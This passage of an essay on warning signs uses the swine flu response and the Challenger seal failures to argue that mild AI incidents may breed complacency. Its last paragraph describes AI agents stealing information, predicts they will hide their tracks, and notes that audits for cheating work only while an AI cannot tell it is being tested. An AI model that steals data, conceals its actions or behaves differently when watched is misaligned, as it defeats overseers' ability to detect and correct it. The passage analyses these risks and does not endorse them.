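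An incident that does little harm can have the opposite effect. The 2009 swine flu pandemic was milder than many experts had feared, and some European politicians accused the World Health Organization of exaggerating the threat. NASA made a worse mistake with the seals on the space shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers found damage to a seal after a flight in 1981, but shuttles kept returning safely with similar damage, and managers gradually accepted it as normal. In January 1986 a seal failed and the shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing all seven people on board. The managers had grown more confident with each safe return, although those returns were poor evidence of how close they were to disaster.

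So far, AI incidents have caused what Christiano calls "very small-scale harms". Companies learned something from them, since they led to pauses and the use of outside evaluators. But there are signs that people are getting used to them. In November Mowshowitz described another rise in computer failures, most of them accompanied by assurances that there had been no cyberattack. The explanations included AI overloading a system and an urgent security fix crashing it. Even if every explanation was true, people who hear such reports each week may stop paying attention, and a real attack would be easier to hide among the other failures.

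How much people learn from a failure also depends on whether the next system fails in the same way. Russell compares the agents that have stolen information so far to children breaking into a bank, and thinks agents will eventually hide their tracks well. People are therefore most likely to get a warning from the clumsiest systems. A fall in incidents next year could mean that developers had fixed the problem or that their systems had become better at concealing it. Auditors could try to find out which by secretly testing whether an AI cheats when given the opportunity, but this works only while the AI can't tell that it is being tested.
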